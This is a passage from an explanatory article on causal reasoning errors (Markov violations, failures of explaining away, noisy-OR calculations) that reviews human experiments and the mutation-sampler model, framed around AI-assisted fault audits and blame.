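# Causal reasoning errors in language models and their effect on AI-assisted audits and blame

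## What correct reasoning about causes requires

Causal reasoning is inferring what caused an event, or what it will cause, from knowledge of how things affect one another. Mechanics rely on it to find faults, and courts rely on it to decide who is to blame. Language models, AI systems that produce text in reply to text, now help with this work too. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) points to their growing use in legal and medical decision support. To tell whether a person or a model reasons well about causes, researchers need a standard of correct reasoning, which they generally take from probability theory.

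Suppose an online pharmacy stops taking orders at two in the morning. Its software team had released an update the evening before, which may have contained a serious fault. A cooling unit in the server room may also have failed and let the machines overheat. Neither fault makes the other more likely. An investigator finds in the maintenance log that the cooling unit did fail. The log contains nothing about software, but she should now suspect the update less, because the outage was her main reason for suspecting it and now has another explanation. She should not rule the update out, since updates can be faulty on nights when cooling units break. Lowering her suspicion too little would leave the software team with blame that the evidence does not support, while lowering it too much could let a faulty update go back into service.

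### Causal networks and the Markov condition

The standard tool for such problems is the causal network (also called a causal Bayes net), a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of its direct causes' values. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of any full set of values for the variables. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the network includes, because adding a variable in the middle of an arrow makes a direct cause indirect.

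Networks of any size are built from three basic shapes. In a chain, one thing causes a second, which causes a third. In the gas grill example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the knob sets the gas level, which sets the height of the flame. In a common-cause network, one cause has two effects, as when a power cut puts out the lights in a house and stops its internet router. In a common-effect network, or collider, two causes share one effect. For example, rain and a lawn sprinkler can each wet the grass. The pharmacy's outage has the same shape.

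What the arrows imply about probabilities follows from the Markov condition: once a variable's direct causes are known, it is independent of everything except its own effects, direct and indirect. Two variables are independent when learning the state of one leaves the probability of the other where it was. Someone who can read the gas level on the grill learns nothing more about the flame by looking at the knob. In the house, a dead router is a reason to think that the lights are out, but only for someone who does not know about the power. Once the electricity company confirms the cut, the router adds nothing. Philosophers call this screening off, and write it as an equation in which the bar stands for "given":

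P(lights out | power cut, router dead) = P(lights out | power cut)

In a common-effect network, such as rain and a sprinkler both wetting the grass, the two causes have no causes of their own in the network, so they start out independent. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) explains that they remain independent only while the effect is unknown, whereas in a chain or a common-cause network, knowing the middle variable makes the outer two independent. Correlations alone cannot distinguish a chain from a common-cause network, because both produce the same pattern of dependence and independence. If there are no hidden common causes, only a common-effect network produces two causes that are unrelated overall but related once the effect is fixed.

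A Markov violation is a judgment that treats two variables as linked where the Markov condition makes them independent. Such a judgment is a mistake only if the network is correct. If the pharmacy's managers had cut the budgets for both maintenance and software testing, cooling failures and faulty updates would tend to occur together, and a network that omitted the budget cut would wrongly show them as independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other ways the condition can fail, including coarse measurement. If a log records only that the temperature was "high", one effect of the heat can still help predict another, because it indicates how high the temperature was. A person who sees a link where the experimenter drew none may therefore be reasoning correctly about a more complete network.

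What someone can infer from a fact also depends on whether they observed it or brought it about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a passer-by who sees lights on in a house and can infer that somebody is home, which a person who switched the lights on could not infer from them. Setting a variable directly cuts the arrows that normally lead into it in a causal diagram, so its state no longer carries information about its usual causes. The pharmacy's investigator is reading a log, so she is observing.

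### Explaining away and the noisy-OR rule

Explaining away occurs when confirming one cause of an observed effect makes another cause less probable. For example, a man finds his lawn wet in the morning and concludes that his sprinkler ran. He then reads that it rained overnight and becomes less sure. If he had read that the night was dry, he would have become more sure.

The size of the drop depends on how the causes combine, and the usual assumption is a rule called the noisy-OR:

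P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m1)^C1 × (1 − m2)^C2

Here C1 and C2 equal 1 when a cause is present and 0 when it is absent. The background rate, b, is the probability that the effect occurs when none of the listed causes is present, so it covers all unlisted causes. The causal strengths, m1 and m2, are the probabilities that each cause, when present, produces the effect by itself. The effect is absent only if the background causes fail to produce it (probability 1 − b) and every cause that is present also fails (probability 1 − m for each). These failures are independent, so the probability of the effect is one minus the product of their probabilities. An absent cause has an exponent of 0, so its factor is 1 and doesn't change the product. When both strengths are 1 and the background rate is 0, the rule is the same as logical "or".

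Suppose that each of the pharmacy's two possible causes has a prior probability of .33 (its probability before anyone knows of the outage) and a strength of .67, and that the background rate is .20. The rule then gives three probabilities of an outage:

- with neither cause present, .20
- with one cause present, 1 − (.80 × .33) = .736
- with both present, 1 − (.80 × .33 × .33) = .913

(The .33 in these lines is 1 − .67, the chance that a cause which is present fails to act. That it equals the prior is a coincidence of the numbers.) Each of the four possible nights then has a probability of having happened and ended in an outage:

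| Update faulty? | Cooling failed? | Probability beforehand | Probability of an outage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | .33 × .33 = .1089 | .913 | .099 |
| Yes | No | .33 × .67 = .2211 | .736 | .163 |
| No | Yes | .67 × .33 = .2211 | .736 | .163 |
| No | No | .67 × .67 = .4489 | .20 | .090 |

The products add up to .515, the overall probability of an outage. The investigator can calculate the probability of a faulty update given her evidence by adding up the rows that fit the evidence and include a faulty update, then dividing by the total for all rows that fit the evidence.

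- Before the outage, the probability that the update is faulty is .33.
- Once the outage has happened, it is (.099 + .163) / .515 = .51.
- If the log confirms the cooling failure, only the rows with a cooling failure remain, and it is .099 / (.099 + .163) = .38.
- If the log rules the cooling failure out, it is .163 / (.163 + .090) = .64.

So confirming the cooling failure should lower her estimate for the other cause from .51 to .38, most of the way back to its starting level but not all the way, because an outage is still somewhat more likely with both causes at work than with the cooling failure alone. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, describe the limiting case in which the confirmed cause is certain to produce the effect. It then accounts for the effect entirely, so belief in the other cause returns exactly to its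 starting level.

### Two scores

Researchers summarize these patterns with two numbers, both of which Dettki and colleagues define. The explaining-away score is the probability of one cause when the other is absent minus its probability when the other is present, given in both cases that the effect has occurred. In the pharmacy's case it is .64 − .38 = .26. A score of zero or below means no explaining away.

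The Markov-violation score measures how much the probability of one cause differs between when the other cause is known to be present and when it is known to be absent, before anyone knows about the effect. For independent causes the score should be zero, since the update has a .33 probability of being faulty whether or not the cooling fails that night. Dettki and colleagues take the absolute value of the difference, so their score gives the size of a violation but not its direction.

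The two scores differ in how firm a standard they provide. Zero is the right Markov-violation score whatever the priors and strengths may be, provided the causes really are independent. The right explaining-away score depends on all the numbers, and the background rate has an especially large effect on it. With the priors and strengths held at .33 and .67, the investigator's belief that the update is faulty should run as follows:

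| Background rate | After the outage | Cooling failure confirmed | Cooling failure ruled out | Explaining-away score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .62 | .40 | 1.00 | .60 |
| .20 | .51 | .38 | .64 | .26 |
| .50 | .41 | .36 | .45 | .09 |

Once she has ruled out the cooling unit, an investigator who assumes that nothing else could have caused the outage must be certain that the update did, while one who thinks the system often goes down for unlisted reasons should barely change her confidence in the update as the cause. Both can be applying the rule correctly. When an experiment doesn't state the background rate and the strengths of the causes, as many don't, a low explaining-away score may reflect either an error of inference or a different assumption about the unlisted causes. Several experiments on people have this ambiguity, although people also depart from the rules in ways that no values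 for these numbers would justify.

### When one cause should not explain away another

Confirming one cause sometimes ought to raise belief in another. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, identified the property that decides which way belief should move, and named it product synergy. For two independent causes that are each either present or absent, it comes down to comparing two products. Explaining away is correct when

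P(effect | both) × P(effect | neither) < P(effect | first only) × P(effect | second only)

In the pharmacy's case the left side is .913 × .20 = .18 and the right side is .736 × .736 = .54, so the condition holds by a wide margin. If the two sides are equal, learning that one cause is present should not change belief in the other. If the left side is larger, it should raise that belief.

Causes that are jointly necessary violate the condition. A grill lights only if gas is flowing and someone presses the igniter. A person who sees the flame already knows that both happened, so confirming the gas supply doesn't make it less likely that someone pressed the igniter. If the effect sometimes happens for other reasons too, confirming one cause makes the other more likely. The pharmacy's case would show this if the update and the cooling failure brought the system down only in combination, with a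 joint strength of .67, and the other numbers stayed the same. The outage would then raise the probability of a faulty update from .33 to .48. Confirming the cooling failure would raise it further to .64, while ruling out that failure would return it to .33. The explaining-away score would be −.31, and an investigator who became less suspicious of the update after finding the broken cooling unit would be making a mistake.

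Unlisted causes can produce the same reversal less obviously. In *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, Druzdzel and Henrion (2013, first published in 1993) constructed a case with three causes in which the first two explain each other away whenever the third is known to be present or known to be absent. If the third is unknown and has an even chance of being present, confirming the first cause makes the second more likely. They also proved that this cannot happen under the noisy-OR, where independent causes of an observed effect always compete. Experimenters mostly design their materials to fit the noisy-OR, but someone investigating a real failure has no guarantee that it applies.

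Correlation between the causes can also weaken or reverse explaining away. Cruz and colleagues imagine two kinds of mosquito that carry the same fever and rarely bite, but almost always bite together when they do. A feverish patient who learns of a bite from one kind should think a bite from the other more likely. The same holds for the pharmacy if budget cuts link its two causes. Suppose that 80 percent of cooling failures coincide with a faulty update, while each cause keeps its overall probability of .33 and the outage still follows the noisy-OR. After the outage, the probability of a faulty update is .63, and a confirmed cooling failure raises it to .83. A weaker correlation would shrink the explaining-away effect without reversing it.

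Explaining away should also be absent when the effect is known not to have occurred. If the pharmacy ran all night, the probability of a faulty update falls from .33 to .14, and under the noisy-OR it stays at .14 whether or not the cooling unit broke. Cruz and colleagues single out this case as a useful test, because anyone who changes their estimate after learning about the cooling unit must be assuming that the causes interact or are correlated, or using some other rule.

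### Discounting in social psychology

Social psychologists studied a closely related inference under the name "discounting", mostly by asking why a person had acted in a certain way. In an early account from 1972, Harold Kelley said that when several causes are each sufficient for an effect and one of them is present, there is no need to invoke the others. Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, report that theorists do not agree on how to define discounting. They distinguish it from explaining away by where belief in the original cause ends up. If that belief returns to its level before the effect was observed, the reasoner has explained the cause away, and if it falls below that level, the reasoner has discounted it. Work on causal networks uses "explaining away" more broadly for any drop in belief, including the partial drop from .51 to .38.

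When two causes exclude each other, learning that one is present can correctly lower the probability of the other below its starting level. If two clerks never work the same shift, for example, proof that one was on duty clears the other completely. Such a drop is incorrect when the causes are independent and each makes the effect more likely, because it would require the effect to be less likely with both causes present than with one.

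Some discounting in the older experiments came from the way researchers asked the question. Khemlani and Oppenheimer describe a common method in which participants marked a single scale with the person at one end and the situation at the other, so giving more credit to one automatically gave less to the other. Many of the effects disappeared when researchers used a separate scale for each.

Studies of discounting also often asked whether a cause had influenced the event, rather than whether it was present. In the first of three experiments in Fischhoff and Shaklee's *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* (1977), the presence of a second possible cause did not change how likely people thought it was that the first had influenced the event. Their estimates fell when the experimenters said that the second cause had definitely influenced it. The noisy-OR also distinguishes presence from influence.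 After the outage, the probability that the update was faulty and that its fault helped bring the system down is (.33 × .67) / .515 = .43, including cases where the cooling failure would have been enough alone. It falls to .28 once the log confirms the cooling failure. That is below the prior of .33, but the prior was the probability that the fault existed at all, so an observer who compared the two figures would see excessive discounting where there is none. A manager deciding whether to withdraw the update needs the probability that it is faulty, .38, while one judging whether the software team contributed to the outage needs the .28.

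## Experiments on people

Many experiments on explaining away leave people to guess the background rate and the strengths of the causes. Rehder and Waldmann (2017) addressed this in *Failures of Explaining Away and Screening Off in Described Versus Experienced Causal Learning Scenarios*. They gave one group a description of the causes, another a sheet of data from which people could work out the right answers, and a third both. Later tests of language models used the description-only group as the human baseline.

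### Described causes and counted cases

Rehder and Waldmann ran two experiments with 144 undergraduates each, 48 for each kind of information. Participants learned about an economy, a weather system or a society that had three variables, each with two possible values. In the economy, for example, one participant might read that low interest rates and small trade deficits each cause high retirement savings, while another read that high interest rates do. This counterbalancing kept real beliefs about economics from favoring any one answer. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how likely one variable was to have a particular value, based on what they knew about the others.

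Experiment 1 used a common-effect network, and its data sheet listed 27 cases. The effect was present in 14 of them:

| First cause | Second cause | Cases with the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 3 |
| Present | Absent | 5 |
| Absent | Present | 5 |
| Absent | Absent | 1 |

Counting the cases gives the right answers without the noisy-OR. The first cause appears in 8 of the 14 cases, so its probability given the effect is .57. It appears in 3 of the 8 cases where the second cause is present (.38) and in 5 of the 6 where the second cause is absent (.83). The correct explaining-away score is therefore 5/6 − 3/8 = .46.

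The other 13 cases lacked the effect. If 11 of them lacked both causes and the remaining two had one each, the causes are independent across the whole sheet, because the first cause is present in a third of the cases with the second (3 of 9) and a third of those without it (6 of 18).

Participants who had only the description barely lowered their belief in one cause when they learned that the other was present. Before they knew anything about the effect, they also judged one cause more likely when the other was present. This second result is the clearer error. Little explaining away may be correct when causes are weak, and Rottman and Hastie (2015) point out in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?* that a verbal description does not convey how strong the causes are. Judging the causes to be linked would be justified only if participants imagined some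 further connection between them, which is plausible in economics for causes such as interest rates and trade deficits.

Participants who saw only the data sheet made the best judgments, and those who also read a description did worse. *Comparing Mediation Inferences and Explaining Away Inferences on Three Variable Causal Structures* (Derringer and Rottman, 2018) reports explaining away of about .15 and .25 in two of the conditions, well below .46.

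It is surprising that a true description did harm, because knowing which variables cause which helps people who reason with a causal network, and people who only count cases can ignore the description. Both groups with data had the same 27 cases, so missing data cannot explain the difference between them. Reading that low interest rates cause high savings seems to have made people rely less on the counts and more on a general expectation that connected things occur together. Rehder and Waldmann call this associative bias the "rich-get-richer" principle.

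Experiment 2 tested screening off with the same three kinds of information. The screening-off gap is how much more likely people think one variable is when an irrelevant variable is present than when it is absent, even though they know the state of the variable that connects the two. The gap should be zero. Rehder and Waldmann's participants had a positive gap, which Derringer and Rottman give as .06 and .15 in two conditions. It was again smallest for people who had seen only data.

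### Learning from one case after another

Rottman and Hastie tested whether the errors would persist if people saw the cases one at a time, as a doctor sees patients, and earned money for accuracy. In their Study 1, 51 undergraduates at the University of Chicago played the role of physiologists investigating three bodily variables, such as levels of serotonin, epinephrine and dopamine. A diagram showed the causal arrows between the variables. The participants then saw 32 healthy people, one at a time, with each variable marked high or low. The researchers asked them to ignore anything they knew about physiology and to assume that no other variables mattered.

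The questions were about groups instead of probabilities. For example, a participant might imagine 20 new people with a high level of one substance and say how many would have a high level of another. Participants earned 8 cents for each correct answer. Everyone worked through a chain, a common-cause network and a common-effect network, in random order.

In the chain and the common-cause network, the right answer was .75 whether the irrelevant variable was high or low. For the chain, people answered .78 when it was high and .59 when it was low. For the common-cause network, they answered .77 and .65. Nearly all of the error therefore came from cases where the irrelevant variable differed from the relevant one. Of the 51 participants, 44 gave higher answers when the irrelevant variable was high. For 19 of them, the difference was statistically significant based on their own twelve answers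 alone; chance would have produced one or two such participants. None of the seven who leaned the other way did so reliably.

In the common-effect data, each cause was high half the time, had a strength of .50, and the effect never occurred without at least one of them. The answers were further off:

| What people knew besides the effect | Correct probability of the first cause | Average answer |
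|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the second cause | .71 | .59 |
| Second cause present | .60 | .70 |
| Second cause absent | 1.00 | .69 |

When people learned that one cause was present, they judged the other more likely, when they should have judged it less likely. When one cause was absent, leaving only one candidate, they still gave that candidate a probability of no more than .69. The explaining-away score was −.01, when the correct score was .40.

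Allowing for unlisted causes, despite the instructions, probably doesn't explain the participants' score. Only 8 of the 32 cases had neither cause, and a cautious person might not conclude from 8 cases that the effect never happens by itself. But a background rate of .10 would change the correct answers only to .58 with the second cause present and .85 with it absent, a score of .26, which is still far from the participants' score.

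Unlike Rehder and Waldmann's description-only group, these participants had learned that the two causes were unrelated. When the effect was unknown, they put the probability of one cause at .52 if the other was present and .51 if it was absent, almost exactly the correct .50. They still failed to explain away, so a false belief that the causes go together cannot be the only source of weak explaining away.

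How much people explain away depends partly on the probabilities chosen. Rottman and Hastie also ran a version with more extreme probabilities, in which people explained away more, but still too little. Derringer and Rottman report that in a second experiment from Rottman and Hastie's longer 2016 article, the average score was .17, while the correct score was .67.

Study 2 replaced high and low with numbers from 0 to 100, so coarse measurement can no longer explain the screening-off gap. Exact values might also make explaining away easier to see, because if an effect of 100 is the average of two causes and one is 120, the other must be 80.

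Fifty undergraduates saw 32 cases of this kind, and the researchers calculated how far each known value moved their estimates. In the common-cause network, the irrelevant variable still influenced estimates. Its weight should have been 0, but the 95 percent confidence interval was .06 to .31. In the chain, its influence was too small to distinguish from zero. Coarse measurement may therefore account for part of the gap, but not all of it. With numerical values, participants did explain away. Each extra point on one cause should have lowered their estimate for the other by .80 of a point, and the median participant lowered it by .44. Only 5 of the 50 lowered it by more than the correct amount. Unlike the participants in Study 1, this group also linked the two causes when the effect was unknown.

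### Learning with no description

If causal descriptions make judgments worse, leaving them out might prevent the errors. Derringer and Rottman designed their experiment to give people the best chance of avoiding them. They recruited 230 online workers to study invented microbes that differed in features such as the length of their cilia, the color of their cytoplasm and the shape of their nucleus. They did not tell the participants whether or how the features were related. The participants learned from 55 to 58 microbes. For each one, they guessed a feature, revised the guess as they saw the other features, and then saw the answer.

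People made the errors even without instruction, though instruction made them worse in Rehder and Waldmann's experiments. For data that fitted a chain or a common-cause network, the correct answers were .83 with the irrelevant feature present and .80 with it absent, but people averaged .75 and .52. For one common-effect data set, the correct explaining-away score was .35, but people scored .09, which was not reliably different from zero. They also showed no reliable explaining away for a second set, where the correct score was .46. Data alone may have helped less here because people had to remember microbes they saw one at a time, whereas in the other design they could count the rows of a sheet.

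The researchers also chose numbers that put the correct answer between .80 and .83 in every network, so that they could compare the networks directly. People's answers were closer to correct in the common-effect network for one type of question and in the chain or common-cause network for another. Common-effect networks therefore don't seem to be harder in general, although the larger errors in earlier work had suggested that they were.

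### When a cause is ruled out

The counterpart of explaining away is augmentation, in which ruling out one cause of an observed effect should raise belief in the others. Cruz and colleagues tested both with their story of mosquitoes that carry a fever. For each of three kinds of mosquito, an islander had a 70 percent chance of having been bitten by an infected one. A bite from an infected Reb mosquito caused the fever 90 percent of the time, one from a Mar 50 percent and one from a Murb 10 percent. Nothing else caused the fever. Nine in ten people with the fever developed a purple rash, and one in ten people had the rash for other reasons.

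With these numbers, explaining away is a small effect and augmentation a larger one. The probability that a feverish patient was bitten by an infected Reb mosquito is .85. Confirming a Mar bite lowers it to .81, and ruling one out raises it to .97. The 37 participants said only whether the new information made the other bite more likely, less likely or neither. They did this twice for each kind of evidence, which gives 74 answers in each row below. The changes in brackets are averages over the Reb and Mar questions.

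| Evidence | Correct answer | "Higher" | "Same" | "Lower" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, one bite confirmed | Lower (4 points) | 6 | 42 | 26 |
| Fever, one bite ruled out | Higher (16 points) | 49 | 24 | 1 |
| No fever, one bite confirmed | Same | 6 | 37 | 31 |
| No fever, one bite ruled out | Same | 18 | 32 | 24 |
| No rash, one bite confirmed | Higher (4 points) | 5 | 29 | 40 |

Two thirds of the answers showed augmentation and about a third showed explaining away. Cruz and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the correct change, suggesting that people's degrees of belief are too coarse to reflect a shift of 4 points. They rejected the explanation that people find it easier to reason about an absent cause, because in a further condition, where both the rash and one bite were absent, the correct change was again about 4 points and most people again answered "same".

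This is a fair defense of these 37 people, since answering "same" to a change from .85 to .81 is barely a mistake. It is a weaker defense of the participants in other experiments, where the correct changes were larger. Based on Rehder and Waldmann's data sheet, estimates should have dropped 20 points when the second cause was confirmed. Based on Rottman and Hastie's data, they should have dropped 11 points in one case and risen 29 in another, but people raised them by 11 and 10 points respectively.

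In the rows without fever, "same" is correct only if the causes act independently. Half the answers about a confirmed bite were "same". Most of the rest said that it made the other bite less likely. That would be correct if the bites reinforced each other, because when two bites together are far more dangerous than their separate risks suggest, a healthy person who has had one has probably escaped the other. Cruz and colleagues propose that some people read the story this way. But on that reading, ruling out one bite should make the other more likely, and only 18 of 74 answers said so. Some participants may just have assumed that one cause makes the other less likely, whether or not there is a fever to explain.

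Answers to two practice questions were equally inconclusive. If the causes are independent, the probability of both a Reb and a Mar bite is .49, and the probability of at least one is .91. People's answers matched such figures no more often than expected by chance, though most were possible under some relation between the bites. The researchers acknowledge that this does not show that anyone believed the bites were connected.

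The last row of the table shows the one clear failure in the experiment. The lack of a rash suggests that the person has no fever, which makes each bite less likely. A confirmed bite makes the fever more likely, which should slightly raise the chance of another bite. More than half the answers were in the wrong direction. Cruz and colleagues compare this with people's trouble with double negatives, and say the result needs repeating.

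### Causes left in the background

All these experiments asked about causes the participants had in view. In *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference*, Fernbach and Rehder (2013) studied how people treat causes they don't have in view. They taught participants about invented categories, including a type of star called a Myastar. In one version, high density gave a star many planets 40 percent of the time, and other, unnamed features did so either 25 or 75 percent of the time. The correct probability that a dense star has many planets is 55 percent when the figure for the unnamed features is 25 percent, and 85 percent when it is 75 percent.

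Participants tended to predict from the named cause and ignore the others, even when they had a diagram and a single figure for the combined strength of the unnamed causes. Their judgments were close to correct when the experimenters stated whether each alternative cause was present or absent. An earlier study by Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman found that this neglect can make people less confident in an outcome after they hear weak evidence for it. Before the 2010 elections to the US House of Representatives, people who were told that a newspaper had endorsed a single Republican candidate were less willing to bet on a Republican victory than people who were told nothing.

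Neglecting unlisted causes cannot weaken explaining away, because it should make people explain away more. The earlier work by Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman found that people neglected unlisted causes when they predicted an effect from a cause, but neglected them much less when they reasoned from an effect back to its cause.

### How large the errors are

The direction of the errors is far more consistent across experiments than their size. The figures below combine the results above with others that Derringer and Rottman collected, including those from an experiment by Park and Sloman (2013) in which people also learned from cases.

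| Experiment | Screening-off gap | Explaining-away score | Correct explaining-away score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehder and Waldmann, two conditions | .06 and .15 | about .15 and .25 | .46 |
| Park and Sloman, Experiment 3 | −.01 to .21 | not measured | |
| Rottman and Hastie, Study 1 | .19 and .12 | −.01 | .40 |
| Rottman and Hastie (2016), Experiment 2 | | .17 | .67 |
| Derringer and Rottman | .23 (correct: .03) | .09 | .35 |

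People who had data showed between none and about half of the explaining away implied by the numbers. The screening-off gap ranged from zero to about 20 points, with both extremes occurring in a single experiment by Park and Sloman.

Averages also hide much of the variation between people. In the microbe experiment, many answers clustered at 0, .5 and 1, and for one common-effect question most people were near one end of the scale or the other, so a mean near the middle describes few of them. An average score near zero can come from a group in which some people explain away strongly and others do the reverse.

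Part of the shortfall may come from conservative inference, which *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* lists as a third established error, beside Markov violations and failures to explain away. People give answers that are less extreme than the evidence warrants, and this shrinks every difference between two answers. The microbe data allow a rough correction. In the data set with a correct explaining-away score of .35, people's simpler judgments were about half as far from .5 as they should have been. Halving .35 gives about .17, and the observed score was .09, so conservatism might explain much of the shortfall there but probably not all of it. Conservatism cannot create a screening-off gap where the correct answers are equal, or make belief in one cause rise when another is confirmed.

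### Whether the questions produce the errors

A skeptic could attribute the results to the method, since people may have trouble using a 0-to-100 scale or mix up similar questions.

The scale alone is unlikely to explain the errors, because they also appear when people answer in other ways. Rottman and Hastie's participants gave their answers as a number of people out of 20. Rottman and Hastie also report that participants in experiments Rehder published in 2014 only had to choose which of two situations made a cause more probable. Those participants either showed no clear preference or made the choice that contradicts explaining away. The mosquito experiment, which also used no scale, fits better with the view that the scale is to blame, because few of its participants changed their judgment in the wrong direction when a bite was confirmed, and most failed to change it at all.

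People may also be matching labels, guessing that a third variable is "high" because two others are. Rottman and Hastie's design can't rule this out, since a high level of one variable always went with a high level of the next. In Rehder and Waldmann's design, a high value of one variable caused a low value of another for some participants. Derringer and Rottman point out that, with such materials, people can favor the "consistent" answer only by using what they have learned about how the values are related. Derringer and Rottman's own microbe materials guarded against label matching in the same way.

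Rehder has since produced the strongest evidence that the screening-off gap does not come from a fault in the method. In the experiment, 112 students learned about four variables, in which one cause promoted two intermediate variables and both of these promoted a final effect. Once people know the state of the first cause, the two intermediate variables should be independent, but the students judged one of them 9.6 points more likely when the other was present. Half of the students answered the same questions after reading that one of the links prevented its effect instead of promoting it. The intermediate variables were still independent given the first cause, but the gap shrank to 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Careless reading or an awkward slider should have affected both groups equally.

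Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments*, measured how much one person's answers to equivalent questions varied. Participants answered six types of question about common-cause networks, each in four versions and in five subject areas. Rehder reports that a model in which people estimate probabilities by imagining a small number of cases explained this variation better than imprecise hand movements or misread questions did. The finding concerns only the variation in people's answers, and their average could still be off for another reason.

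Someone who overlooks what they were told about a cause can appear to make a screening-off error. In the house with the power cut, a person who misses the electricity company's confirmation will correctly treat the dead router as evidence about the lights. This misreading would not explain why Rehder and Waldmann's description-only participants linked two independent causes. To make that error by misreading, they would have to suppose that the effect had occurred, which would make one cause evidence against the other, whereas these participants took it as evidence that the other was present.

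People might also understand the wording of a question but interpret "probability" differently. Tešić (2020), in *Explanation and argument*, considers a propensity interpretation, on which a probability is a fixed tendency of a thing. Someone who thinks a coin has a fixed, even chance of landing heads may still say "one half" after hearing evidence about how a particular toss came out. Such a person never explains away a cause, because observing the effect never changed their estimate. This could account for some of the people who answer "same" or repeat the starting probability. It fits Rottman and Hastie's results less well. Their participants started from .50 and gave .70 for a cause after learning that the other was present, and the question they answered, about how many of 20 people would have a high level, is hard to interpret as being about a fixed tendency.

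## Why people make these errors

Psychologists explain these errors in two main ways. Some hold that people have the right causal network in mind but work out its implications from too few imagined examples. Others hold that people reason correctly about a different network from the experimenter's, perhaps one with a hidden cause. The two explanations lead to different predictions about when the errors should grow, shrink or change direction, and several experiments provide relevant evidence.

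### The mutation sampler

Davis and Rehder (2020), in *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning*, proposed that people imagine possible states of a system one after another and judge from the small collection that results. They called their model the mutation sampler. The pharmacy's case has three variables (the update, the cooling unit and the outage), so there are eight possible nights. The investigator would proceed like this:

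1. Start by imagining a night with everything present (faulty update, failed cooling, outage) or one with everything absent. Each start has an even chance.
2. Pick one of the three variables at random and imagine the same night with that variable changed. This is the "mutation".
3. Compare the probabilities of the two nights. If the new night is at least as probable, move to it. If it is less probable, divide its probability by that of the current night, and move with that chance. Otherwise stay.
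4. Count the night she is now on as the next sample, even if she stayed, and go back to step 2 until she has enough samples.
5. Answer the question from the tally.

Suppose she starts with everything present, which has a probability of .099. She imagines that the cooling unit worked, leaving a faulty update and an outage. That night is more probable (.163), so she moves to it. Next she imagines the same night without the outage (.058). This is .36 times as probable as the night she is on, so she would move about one time in three. Suppose she stays and counts her current night again. Then she imagines that the update was sound, which leaves an outage with no listed cause (.090, a ratio of .55), and this time she moves.

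She now has four samples, all with an outage. The cooling failed in one, and the update was faulty that night. The cooling worked in the other three, and the update was faulty in two of those. So a faulty update looks more likely in her samples when the cooling failed, the reverse of explaining away.

Another run would give another tally. The last column below averages over all possible runs of four samples:

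| Update faulty? | Cooling failed? | Outage? | True probability | Average share of four samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | .099 | .218 |
| Yes | Yes | No | .009 | .008 |
| Yes | No | Yes | .163 | .122 |
| No | Yes | Yes | .163 | .122 |
| Yes | No | No | .058 | .034 |
| No | Yes | No | .058 | .034 |
| No | No | Yes | .090 | .056 |
| No | No | No | .359 | .405 |

Short runs include the two starting nights too often. Both causes are present on one of these nights and absent on the other, so they seem to occur together. Explaining away is weaker for a related reason. It works only if outages with both causes are fairly rare compared with outages where only the cooling failed, and in a short run they are not.

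Step 3 follows a standard statistical rule, Metropolis-Hastings, which guarantees that in a long enough run each state turns up as often as its true probability requires. The starting point then stops mattering, and both errors fade:

| Probability of a faulty update, given | 4 samples | 12 samples | 100 samples | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling failed, outage unknown | .59 | .43 | .34 | .33 |
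| Cooling worked, outage unknown | .25 | .31 | .33 | .33 |
| Outage, cooling failed | .64 | .48 | .39 | .38 |
| Outage, cooling worked | .69 | .66 | .65 | .64 |

Davis and Rehder assume that people take about a dozen samples. This requires little memory, because a run of 12 samples in a network of five variables visits, on average, about five of the 32 possible states.

Davis and Rehder's model starts from an all-present or all-absent state because in these states no cause lacks its effect and no effect lacks its cause. People can therefore see that these states fit the description without thinking about how strong the causes are, or even which way the arrows point. These states also tend to be probable, so a short run that starts from one is often more accurate overall than a short run that starts at random.

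### How well the sampler fits

Davis and Rehder fitted the sampling model to published data from 690 people who had answered questions about causal networks and 1,044 who had judged whether things belonged to invented categories. Even with a penalty for its extra parameter, the sampling model fitted better than an exact probability calculation in all 19 sets of reasoning data and 21 of the 25 sets of category data.

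Fitting better than an exact calculation is weak evidence for the sampler, because an exact calculation cannot produce a Markov violation with any inputs. Comparing the sampler with altered versions of itself is more informative. On the reasoning data, the full model had an average AIC of 5,305 (AIC measures misfit, so lower is better). Letting the imagined person jump between any two states raised it to 5,334, and letting them start from a random state raised it to 5,452, close to the exact calculation's 5,507. The starting points therefore account for most of the sampler's better fit.

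In a new experiment, Davis and Rehder asked 120 students to spread 50 pennies over the eight states of a system to show how often they expected each one. Although this task didn't require estimating conditional probabilities, students who had learned a common-effect network still placed the pennies as if the two causes tended to occur together. The sampler fitted these placements far better than the exact calculation did. For a common-cause network, the placements also violated the Markov condition, but the exact calculation fitted them better than the sampler once the penalty was applied.

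Mental models theory, an older account, also holds that people reason from imagined possibilities, but it treats every possibility as equally likely. Rehder (2024) worked out its predictions in the supplemental materials for *Extending a Rational Process Model of Causal Reasoning*. In the theory's fullest version for a common-effect network, learning that one cause is present raises the probability of the other from .40 to .50, which resembles the human error. But once the effect is known, the probability of one cause is .50 whether or not the other is confirmed, so the theory predicts no explaining away. It also predicts perfect screening off in a common-cause network, which people do not show.

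### Mixing causes that promote and causes that prevent

The better evidence for the sampler comes from errors it predicted before anyone had looked for them, because a model built to reproduce known errors should fit those errors anyway.

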